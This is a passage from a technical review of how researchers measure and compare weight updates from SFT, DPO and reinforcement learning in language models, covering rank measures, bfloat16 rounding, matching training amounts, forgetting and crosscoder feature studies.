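| Participation ratio | 1/Σ*pᵢ*² | 1.54 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/*p*₁ | 1.25 |

The same update has full rank by the threshold count, which counts each of the four weak directions the same as the strong one. Its stable rank is a quarter of full rank, because that measure depends only on how far the strongest direction dominates.

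Altaf found this disagreement in his SFT update for Qwen2.5 0.5B. As a noise baseline, he measured the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. All values are fractions of the maximum rank.

| Measure | SFT update | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 |
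| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 |

The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so two correct measures of its rank give very different results. Its threshold count is 97% of full rank, which is almost indistinguishable from noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, though most of the energy is in the tail.

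The threshold is also arbitrary. Raising it from 1% to 10% of σ₁ moves the update from 2% below noise to 18% below.

These numbers mean little without the value for random noise of the same shape. The stable rank of an *m* by *n* random matrix is close to *mn*/(√*m* + √*n*)², which is only about a quarter of the maximum when the matrix is square. A reading of 0.25 for a square matrix might therefore look concentrated and still be pure noise.

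The pretrained weights also have a stable rank (0.178) well below that of noise, as do the Wikipedia and code controls. A LoRA update needs a different noise baseline, such as the product of two random thin matrices of the same rank, because every low-rank adapter would look concentrated compared with a full random matrix.

### A random update of the same size

Some researchers compare the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after training, rather than measuring the rank of the update. In the 2025 paper *Timber*, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found that post-training left the entropy effective rank of the weights almost unchanged, at about 85% of the maximum. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, in line with a popular hypothesis that it mostly teaches a model a style of answering.

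Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3 0.6B and then added a control. He replaced the real update to each pretrained matrix with a random update of exactly the same size, and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Weights | Change in effective rank | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | | 59.5% |
| Pretrained plus random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Pretrained plus random directions with the real singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
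| Post-trained (pretrained plus real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

The random update destroyed most of the model's ability to do mathematics but changed the effective rank by only half a percent. Many of the damaged model's answers reached the length limit, but even among the finished ones, only 7–8% were right, compared with 63% for the pretrained model. A nearly constant effective rank therefore doesn't show whether a change is useful, superficial or severely damaging.

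Adding Δ*W* to *W* changes each singular value of *W* by at most the largest singular value of Δ*W*. A small update therefore barely changes the largest singular values of *W*, even if it completely changes the model's behaviour.

This shows only that the effective rank can't tell us whether post-training is deep. The real updates did have some structure. Across seven pairs of models, they changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random updates of the same size did.

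*Timber* also proposes an edit based on the effective rank of the update. It keeps the strongest directions and shrinks the rest, typically to a fifth of their size. In Qwen3 0.6B, the strongest directions hold 98.9% of the update's energy, so the edit affects only about 1% of it. Altaf found that the edit had no measurable effect on GSM8K, but that scaling the whole update down to about 75% raised accuracy by 3.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *Timber* reports a gain of 5.1 points for this model. Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.0, under different test settings.

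A random update is a useful control for claims that depend only on the size of a change. It's less useful as a baseline for features, because it may leave the model unable to do arithmetic, and a model that damaged may differ from its base in almost every activation.

### Weights that never changed

Rounding can erase small changes during training as well as when a developer releases the weights. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.00002, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.00002 per step. If the program stores the weight only in bfloat16, each step rounds back to the old value, however long training lasts. If it also keeps a 32-bit copy, the steps accumulate there, and the rounded value changes after about four steps in the same direction.

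Altaf's first runs stored the weights in bfloat16, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. The update he had measured was an artifact of rounding. When he repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, at most about 0.001% stayed the same.

The check is to count the entries of Δ*W* that are exactly zero. The share was between 1.5% and 3.1% for most of the released instruct models tested, but 14% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and higher for the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2 1B. Rounding can also make the rank look higher than it is, because it adds many tiny singular values. The OLMo reinforcement learning update has 92% of full rank when measured by counting singular values above a threshold, but only 3% of its directions are stronger than rounding alone could produce.

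*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves at least 70% of weights unchanged, while SFT often leaves only 5–15% unchanged. For Tulu 3 8B, the figures were 6.8% after SFT and 76.0% after DPO, which the study groups with reinforcement learning. The study counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001. This fixed tolerance can miss real changes, because many weights are small enough for bfloat16 to record changes below that limit.

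The gap remains under a more careful measurement. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test adapted to bfloat16 and finds that 36% to 92% of weights stay the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

This is probably because reinforcement learning uses smaller steps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that an update during GRPO training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed more than 99% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.61% of their bfloat16 copies. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor. In its experiments, GRPO became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, and at lower rates most individual weight updates are too small to change the bfloat16 values.

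Before concluding that reinforcement learning causes sparse updates, a researcher should train an SFT control at the same low learning rate and compare both models using their 32-bit weights.

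## How should the amount of training be matched?

Researchers can't match two training methods on every measure of training at once, so they should match the quantity that the claim holds fixed and report the others. SFT and reinforcement learning can use the same prompts for the same number of steps and still differ tenfold in the tokens they process, and by a much larger factor in how much they change the weights. A feature that appears in only one of the two models may then reflect the amount of training rather than the method.

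### What "the same amount" can mean

Suppose a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on 3,200 mathematics prompts for one epoch (one pass through the data). Each prompt has 100 tokens, and each step uses 32 prompts. For each prompt, the SFT run trains on one written answer of 200 tokens, while the GRPO run samples eight answers of 300 tokens each. In half of the GRPO groups, the eight answers are all right or all wrong, so their advantages are zero and they add nothing to the update.

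| Quantity | SFT | GRPO | Question that matching it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3,200 | 3,200 | How do the methods differ on the same data? |
| Tokens processed | 0.96 million | 10.2 million | Does the amount of text explain the change? |
| Tokens that carry loss | 0.64 million | 3.84 million | Does the amount of training signal explain it? |
| Optimiser steps | 100 | 100 | How do the recipes compare as used? |
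| Floating-point operations | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | Which method achieves more on one computing budget? |
| Size of weight change | 1.0% | 0.05% | Does direction matter beyond distance? |
| Divergence from the base's outputs | 0.30 | 0.05 | Do the methods differ beyond how far they move behaviour? |
| Task accuracy | 70% | 64% | How do two routes to one skill differ? |

The operation counts assume six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token, a common rule of thumb. The results in the last three rows are invented. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln π(*y*) − ln π′(*y*) over answers *y* sampled from the base model, where π(*y*) and π′(*y*) are the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to *y*.

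Matching the amount of training on one measure creates a mismatch on another. SFT would need six epochs to match GRPO's number of tokens that contribute to the loss, but that would take 600 steps instead of 100. Matching GRPO's computation would take about 14 epochs.

In practice, reinforcement learning can change a model's weights much less than SFT does. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average update size of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT, a factor of roughly 250. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the two methods using the same dataset size and number of steps, and reinforcement learning still changed the weights less.

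### Tokens or steps

Even two runs with the same objective can be impossible to match on both tokens and steps. The instruction and code runs in Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* matched on tokens but not on steps. Python files are long, so each step of the code run on Qwen covered about 7,600 tokens, compared with 2,800 for the instruction run. He then trained another code model on each base, using 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens to roughly match the instruction run's number of steps.

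| Base and training data | Steps | Size of update | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, instructions | 1,840 | 10.4 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, code, same tokens | 680 | 6.3 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, code, same steps | 1,820 | 10.1 | 0.114 |
| SmolLM2 360M, instructions | 1,840 | 14.9 | 0.025 |
| SmolLM2 360M, code, same tokens | 720 | 8.8 | 0.034 |
| SmolLM2 360M, code, same steps | 1,800 | 14.6 | 0.042 |

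On Qwen, the result depends on whether the control matches tokens or steps. The code and instruction updates have almost the same stable rank with equal tokens, but differ by 0.017 with equal steps. That difference is more than ten times the largest shift that a second seed produced in any of the SFT, Wikipedia or code runs. Matching steps also made the updates nearly equal in size, but it meant training on more code text. Altaf ran each step-matched control only once, and the experiment can't show whether the extra steps or the extra text changed the update's shape.

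His broader conclusion, that instruction tuning has no special shape, doesn't depend on this choice. The Wikipedia run on Qwen took 1,910 steps, so it nearly matched the instruction run on both tokens and steps, and its stable rank was almost the same.

### More steps without more change

A dose curve shows how a measurement changes with the amount of training. Chen and colleagues measured one for DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, using the distance between graphs of the strongest feature links. They trained four runs for 12 steps, then four more for 60 steps with a checkpoint saved at step 29. At steps 12, 29 and 60, they compared the distances from the base model with the rerun band.

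| DPO steps | Between reruns | From the base | Average from the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 0.0327 | 3 of 4 |
| 29 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0329 | 1 of 4 |
| 60 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 0.0342 | 3 of 4 |

Training for five times as many steps increased the average distance by less than 5%. The count in the last column fell and then rose because the distances lie at the edge of the band, where a shift of 0.001 (about five links out of 10,000) can move a run into or out of the band. The withdrawn claim that DPO's effect became easier to detect with more training was based on counts of 0, 2 and 4, obtained before Chen and colleagues matched the GPUs.

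DPO may have kept changing the model after 12 steps, even though the curve is flat. Switching GPUs alone shifted these graphs by about as much as DPO did, so almost any small disturbance may produce a distance of this size. Changes from training could therefore grow without moving the average much. The same may be true of a GRPO run whose distance from the base stayed flat between steps 100 and 300.

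At 29 steps, the SFT runs were on average 1.8 times as far from the base as the DPO runs. This compares whole recipes, which differ in more than the objective. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, and only SFT used dropout. The SFT runs also went through their 900 examples only once, while 29 steps of DPO went through its 398 pairs more than twice.

Chen and colleagues considered training DPO until its graph had moved as far as SFT's. They decided against it in advance because they would have had to keep checking the distance to decide when to stop, and that distance was the result they wanted to report.

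### Lowering SFT's learning rate

The learning rate can distort a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning, as it did between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The clearest evidence comes from a dispute about forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO across several models and tasks. They attribute this to the fact that GRPO trains on the model's own current answers.

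*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that much of this forgetting came from the chosen settings. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to call software tools and compared two SFT runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. The run with the lower values scored 1.03 points less on the new task, a difference of one question on a 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. They also repeated the strongest case of SFT forgetting from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, and found that a different SFT setting matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

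The result seems to conflict with an experiment by Chen, Razin and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, SFT on the model's own correct answers caused less forgetting but didn't reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues reduced both the learning rate and the batch size, and smaller batches give more steps per epoch. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, models trained with smaller batches generally learned the new task at least as well without forgetting more. A third epoch at a low rate helped slightly but didn't fully make up for the lower rate.

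Tuning each method's settings reduces the difference between methods but does not always remove it. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model generates its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see the example answer. They chose each method's settings to maximise the gain on the new task minus the loss of earlier abilities.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
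|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are close on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam SDFT does better on both the new task and existing abilities. If the chemistry settings had been chosen by the new-task score alone, SFT would have gained another 2.2 points on the new task and lost another 7.1 on existing abilities. A study tuned this way might have described SFT as far more destructive than it needs to be.

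Lower learning rates don't always preserve a model's other abilities either. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3 14B for one epoch at two rates. At 0.00005, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 0.00001, it fell to 40.5%, even though the model learned less competition mathematics. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the mathematics score by ten points but left instruction following at 41.6%. Learning rate and training length interact, so a researcher can't treat a lower rate as equivalent to less training.

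Anyone who attributes an internal change to SFT should therefore try several learning rates for each method. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this only for the rival method, SDFT, comparing its results at five or six rates with a single run of the paper's own method. This guards against the paper's method doing better only because SDFT was badly tuned, but it doesn't show how much the paper's method depends on its own learning rate.

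### Matching the size of the update

If two updates are equally large but have different effects, their direction must matter. Comparing updates of equal size is therefore useful, but it is hard to do for SFT and reinforcement learning because SFT's updates are 250 times as large. To match them, SFT would have to stop almost immediately, or reinforcement learning would have to continue far beyond normal use.

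Alternatively, the researcher can rescale a finished update by multiplying Δ*W* by a constant and adding the result to the base weights, though this produces a model that no training run would have reached. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out two further complications. If the researcher adds the rescaled update to another change, the total distance depends on the angle between them. Two updates of length 1 give a total of 2 if they point the same way and about 1.4 if they are at right angles. If the researcher keeps only the strongest direction of an update and restores the original size, that direction becomes much stronger than training made it. A direction with 4% of the energy would grow by a factor of 1/√0.04, or five.

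Comparisons of direction also depend on where each run started. *GRRR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after SFT moved the weights nearly at right angles to the SFT update. When SFT and reinforcement learning were run separately from the same base, their updates were much more alike.

The size of the weight change may also be a poor guide to forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of how far the weights had moved, and none distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) nevertheless suggests that SFT overwrites what reinforcement learning taught because SFT makes larger updates, and that the reverse might happen if reinforcement learning made the larger ones. Testing this would require matching the size of the two methods' updates.

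### Matching on an outcome can hide the effect

A training method may affect a feature through the quantity that the researcher matches, in which case matching removes that part of the effect. For example, in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the base on the new task, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change.

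An SFT model and a reinforcement learning model with the same KL divergence from the base model would have forgotten about equally. The choice of method still matters for forgetting, because reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence and therefore forgot less. Matching on KL divergence tests only whether the method has any effect *apart from* how far it moves the model's outputs.

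The KL result is weaker in language models, where the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. It may also depend on the text used to measure the divergence. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured it on tests of older abilities and found that their reinforcement learning model had diverged further than their SFT model but forgotten less. Researchers who match models on KL should report which text they used to measure it.

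Matching on accuracy can hide an effect in the same way. Suppose GRPO strengthens a feature for checking one's work, and that feature makes the model more accurate. To match a weaker SFT model, the researcher would pick an early GRPO checkpoint, from before the feature had grown, and the comparison would miss the change that the study was meant to find. If the researcher picks the checkpoint by its score on a small test, the choice also partly reflects luck, so the researcher should confirm on separate questions that the two models perform equally well.

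### Comparing whole curves

Researchers who save checkpoints throughout training don't need to choose a single match in advance. They can plot the same feature against steps, update size, divergence and accuracy, and see which conclusions hold across these comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues did something similar for forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning still achieved better trade-offs, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of one pair of final models, although the results of Joshi and colleagues suggest that the SFT curve depends on which settings the search includes.

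*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares checkpoints throughout training to rule out the amount of training as an explanation. It trains four base models on useful answers, safe answers or compliance with harmful requests, with five runs of each, and saves checkpoints at 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The updates grew substantially under all three objectives. But a score meant to detect harmful training was consistently higher for the harmful runs, and it stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations of base model and harmless objective. If the score had only measured the amount of training, it should have risen in all eight.

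Curves can also show that a difference appears only at some amounts of training. Rojas Nunez and colleagues identified the attention heads that a base model used to answer chemistry questions, then checked how many remained in use after training. At low scores on the new task, SFT and reinforcement learning preserved similar shares of these heads. At the highest scores, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more than SFT. A study that matched the models at a low score would have found almost no difference. However, the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model and so had more training in total, which may explain part of the difference.

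When two curves cross, neither method changes the feature more in general, and an endpoint comparison would depend on when training stopped. The next step is to plot the feature against something other than steps. In this invented example, a researcher measures a feature for checking one's work:

| Steps | SFT accuracy | SFT feature | GRPO accuracy | GRPO feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
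| 100 | 65% | 1.25 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 68% | 1.40 | 70% | 1.50 |
| 400 | 69% | 1.45 | 78% | 1.90 |

The feature is stronger in the SFT model at 100 steps and in the GRPO model at 200, so their curves cross when plotted against training steps. When plotted against accuracy, all eight points lie on one line, with the feature rising by 0.05 for every percentage point. The methods learn at different speeds and reach different final scores, but the feature rises with accuracy in the same way in both. If the feature had measured 1.9 in the GRPO model at 65% accuracy, where it measures 1.25 in the SFT model, the two models would differ internally at the same level of skill.

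Early checkpoints need particular care because features may settle at different speeds, as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports for SFT and reinforcement learning. Many recipes also lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the 200-step checkpoint of a 400-step run differs from the final checkpoint of a run planned to last 200 steps. A claim about the shorter recipe needs a separate 200-step run. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, so saving more of them doesn't replace reruns with other seeds. If the curves cross but the gap between them is smaller than the variation between reruns at the same amount of training, the crossing may be noise.

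## When can a feature change be credited to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning?

Researchers can credit a feature change to a training method only if they have a comparison model trained from the same base checkpoint, with the same data and settings but a different method. Published comparisons of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning rarely meet that standard, because each method usually comes with its own data and learning rate. The differences they report therefore reflect the combination of method, data and learning rate. Experiments on forgetting suggest that much of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning comes from the training answers, especially who wrote them and how recently.

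### Recipe effects and objective effects

A *recipe effect* is the difference between models trained with two complete recipes, while an *objective effect* is the difference when only the loss function changes. Suppose SFT on a teacher's answers adds 100 features to a model and GRPO adds 20. The recipe effect is 80 features. If SFT on the same answers that GRPO used, at the same learning rate, adds 30, the objective effect is 10. The other 70 come from differences in the answers and the learning rate.

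Four studies show how hard it is to get from the first kind of effect to the second. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues) compares SFT with GRPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues) compares six preference-training methods. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Chen and colleagues compare SFT with DPO.

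| Study | Main claim | Held fixed | Also varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | SFT adds many specialised features, GRPO few | Base, 47,000 problems, one epoch | Author of the answers, learning rate |
| Sinha and colleagues | Six methods reshape features in different ways | Base, rank-16 adapters, one epoch | Learning rate, dataset variant, layer, cut-offs |
| Boughorbel and colleagues | SimPO strengthened some groups of concepts and weakened others | Starting model | Everything in the SimPO recipe |
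| Chen and colleagues | The SFT recipe moves the model further than the DPO recipe | Base, adapter rank, 29 steps | Data, learning rate, dropout |

### A teacher's answers and a fiftyfold learning rate

Shi and colleagues trained every weight of Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems with each method, and later repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO rewarded the model for reaching the right final answer. SFT trained it only on correct, full solutions written by the much larger Qwen3 32B.

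They then trained a crosscoder on each fine-tuned model and its base. For every feature, they divided the length of its direction in the fine-tuned model by the sum of its lengths in both models. After SFT, this ratio was above 0.8 for many features and close to 1 for some. It was near 0 for another sizeable group, which only the base model used. After GRPO, few features had a ratio near 0 or 1. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern.

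The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for GRPO, although the paper states that its design lets any differences "be attributed solely to the training paradigms". At these rates, one SFT step with Adam could change the model about fifty times as much as one GRPO step. GRPO made more updates per batch of problems, which offsets only part of this gap.

The training answers also differed. The SFT models learned to imitate solutions from a teacher with four to eight times as many parameters, while the GRPO models trained on their own attempts. A feature for one of the teacher's habits, such as using a stock phrase before checking a result, would appear only after SFT, but any method that trained on the teacher's solutions might have produced it.

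The measurement may have widened the gap. Half of the text used to train the crosscoders was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, another strong model, and that text probably resembles the teacher's solutions more than the base model's own. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model, so the counts are uncertain.

The replication makes a fluke less likely. If neither recipe tended to add more features, the same one would still add more in all three models with probability 1/4, so the agreement alone is weak evidence, though the gaps look large. However, the recipes differed in the same ways for all three models, so repeating the experiment could not show which difference mattered.

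The test scores help to rule out one explanation and raise another.

| Model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 26.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 77.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 40.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 71.4% | 76.1% |

On Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods reached almost the same mathematics score, so the extra SFT features are not just a result of learning more mathematics. But SFT lowered that model's everyday knowledge score by 47.5 points. Joshi and colleagues found that badly chosen settings can cause much of the forgetting after SFT, and some of the new features may also come from an SFT run that was too aggressive.

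Shi and colleagues also claim that SFT features stabilize early in training, while GRPO features keep changing. They trained a crosscoder at five checkpoints of each run and each time listed the 50 features most specific to the fine-tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from one checkpoint to the next, but the GRPO lists hardly overlapped until late in training.

Noise could also explain the turnover in GRPO's top 50 features. If GRPO creates almost no exclusive features, those 50 come from a large group of near-ties that a little noise would reshuffle. The overlap also depends on features keeping their positions from one crosscoder to the next, but according to the paper, separately trained crosscoders may number their features differently. Comparing top-50 lists from two crosscoders for the same GRPO checkpoint would show how much turnover to expect from noise.

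The results therefore support the claim that, on these problems, the recipe combining SFT on Qwen3 32B's solutions with the higher learning rate produced more features specific to the fine-tuned model than the recipe combining GRPO with the lower learning rate.

### When the layer and cut-offs change with the method

Sinha and colleagues held more of the training fixed across six methods: DPO, GRPO, SimPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. All six methods trained LoRA adapters of the same rank on the same matrices, and all used some version of UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers.

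The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. Probe accuracy is how often a linear probe correctly distinguished preferred from rejected answers, at the layer where it worked best. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10 by another language model.

| Method | Learning rate, millionths | Best layer | Probe accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (instruct model) | | 11 | 84.4% | 6.33 |
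| DPO | 0.5 | 13 | 80.3% | 6.45 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 11 | 84.6% | 6.62 |
| KTO | 0.5 | 24 | 95.8% | 6.31 |
| GRPO | 1 | 13 | 94.6% | 6.36 |
| PPO | 3 | 11 | 84.7% | 6.23 |
| ORPO | 5 | 25 | 78.6% | 2.12 |

According to the study, KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the activations, DPO and ORPO make them harder to read, and PPO and SimPO preserve the original structure. The SimPO result might just mean that the model barely changed, since a learning rate of 0.0000005 is very low for LoRA.

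DPO against SimPO is the closest to a controlled comparison here. Both used the same dataset, learning rate and batch size, though SimPO allowed longer texts. SimPO's probe accuracy was about four points higher on Llama and Qwen, but the two were level on SmolLM3, the third family. If the gap persisted over several runs, it would be reasonable evidence that the training objective had an effect in two families.

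The KTO result is harder to credit to the method. According to the appendix, the probes used answers from "the corresponding UltraFeedback data split", so KTO's probe seems to have had different test data from DPO's. KTO's high accuracy could then come partly from easier data. Easier data can't fully explain GRPO's result, because PPO used the same data variant and its probe accuracy stayed level with the base model's.

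Sinha and colleagues' explanation for KTO's success is also doubtful. They credit a loss that penalises bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones, but their appendix lists a weight of 1.0 for both, so their experiments apparently didn't use this asymmetry.

Another finding may be an effect of depth. The paper reports that SAE features activate about four times as strongly after KTO and ORPO as after the other methods, and concludes that these two concentrate preferences in a few strong features. On Llama, it read those two models at layers 24 and 25 and the others at layers 11 to 13. The Qwen results, sorted by layer, suggest what happened:

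| Layer | Qwen3 4B model | Strength of feature activations (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | GRPO | 301 |
| 21 | SimPO | 311 |
| 22 | DPO | 362 |
| 22 | ORPO | 397 |
| 24 | Base | 573 |
| 24 | KTO | 600 |

The values rise with depth regardless of the training method. At layer 24, where a direct comparison is possible, the KTO model's value is only 5% above the untouched base model's. Measuring every model at every layer would separate the effect of training method from the effect of depth.

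The crosscoder categories have a similar problem. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature counted as "aligned-only" if its direction was even slightly longer in the trained model than in the base model. In the Llama ORPO comparison, it had to be about 3.6 times as long. The different thresholds alone could therefore explain a difference in the number of aligned-only features between ORPO and DPO.

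ORPO needs separate treatment because it severely degraded the Llama model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Qwen's score fell from 7.35 to 5.41. The study reports that ORPO weakens preference-related features, but this happened in Llama and Qwen, so the weakening may be a result of general damage to the models. In SmolLM3, whose score barely moved, probe accuracy and the main feature tracked by the study stayed close to the base. ORPO also had the highest learning rate of the six methods, so rerunning it at a lower learning rate would help test this explanation.

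These comparisons do not include repeated alignment runs. The only mention of several seeds is in a caption to the SAE training curves. The study is therefore good evidence that these 18 training runs changed the models' internals in different ways, but weaker evidence about what their objectives do in general.

### What sibling models add

Boughorbel and colleagues used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 9B's instruct model with a version trained further with SimPO. They sorted the features that differed between the two models into topics. Concepts for instruction following rose by 151.7%, multilingual ability by 43.8% and safety by 32.8%, while concepts for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5% and those for the model's references to itself by 44.1%.

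Comparing a model with one descendant helps explain why one does better than the other. But it can't show that *SimPO* was responsible, because any further training on the same preferences might have had the same effect.

A suitable control already exists. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the method, describes training both a SimPO and a DPO model from this Gemma checkpoint, using UltraFeedback prompts with new answers written by Gemma itself. Boughorbel and colleagues probably studied that SimPO model. If instruction-following concepts also rose by about 150% in the DPO model, the rise would come from the data or from preference training in general. Only changes missing from the DPO model could be credited to SimPO.

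The same developers used SimPO to train three models at different learning rates. These scored between 71.0 and 72.4 on one instruction-following test, compared with 51.1 for the original. Diffing all three would show whether the topic percentages are stable across models with similar scores. If a category's change ranged from 20% to 80% across the three, it would support only a weak claim.

Chen and colleagues trained several siblings for each method. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than any of the four DPO runs, and the gap between the two groups was five times the spread of the SFT runs. Four more DPO runs, each with a different data order, were also much closer to the base than any SFT run.

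That rules out an unlucky seed as the explanation, which a single pair of models or a single run per method can't do. It doesn't rule out SFT's learning rate, which was ten times higher than DPO's. If steps are multiplied by learning rate, even 60 steps of DPO amount to only about a fifth of SFT's 29 steps, so DPO's flat dose curve may not mean that it had reached its limit. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison of two standard recipes and make no claim about the objectives in isolation.

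### Is a comparison of recipes enough?

The best reply to these objections is that practitioners choose whole recipes. Developers who distil a teacher's solutions don't have to use GRPO's learning rate, and GRPO would probably become unstable at the rate that Shi and colleagues used for SFT. Forcing the two methods to share settings could produce a pair of models that no developer would train. A team deciding between distillation and reinforcement learning wants to know what each will do in its usual form, which it can learn by comparing typical recipes.

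That reply works for conclusions about the whole training recipe, but not when a paper attributes the result to the objective. Shi and colleagues suggest that GRPO preserves the base model's features because it scores only the final answer and leaves the reasoning style free. They may be right, but their experiment would have given the same result if the low learning rate were the whole cause.

The distinction also matters when a developer changes one part of the recipe. Suppose a team avoids SFT because it read that SFT adds many specialised features. If those features came from the teacher's answers, the team could have kept SFT and trained on the model's own solutions, but it can't tell from a recipe effect whether this would work.

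### Do self-generated answers explain the difference?

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, and much of the difference seems to come from training on the model's own answers, provided that the model keeps producing new ones. The evidence is about lost abilities and changed outputs, and nobody appears to have run the same test on features.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues trained some models on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, some on correct answers that the model itself had written before training, and some with GRPO. The table shows each model's average drop, in percentage points, on tasks it had not trained on.

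| Model and training task | SFT, teacher's answers | SFT, own answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

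When the model's own answers replaced the teacher's, forgetting fell in three of the six cases and rose slightly in the other three. On this evidence alone, the source of the answers doesn't explain GRPO's advantage.

The result changed when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. SFT on these answers matched or beat the task accuracy of SFT on the teacher's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to GRPO. Both experiments used the ordinary SFT loss, so most of the benefit did not require a reinforcement learning objective.

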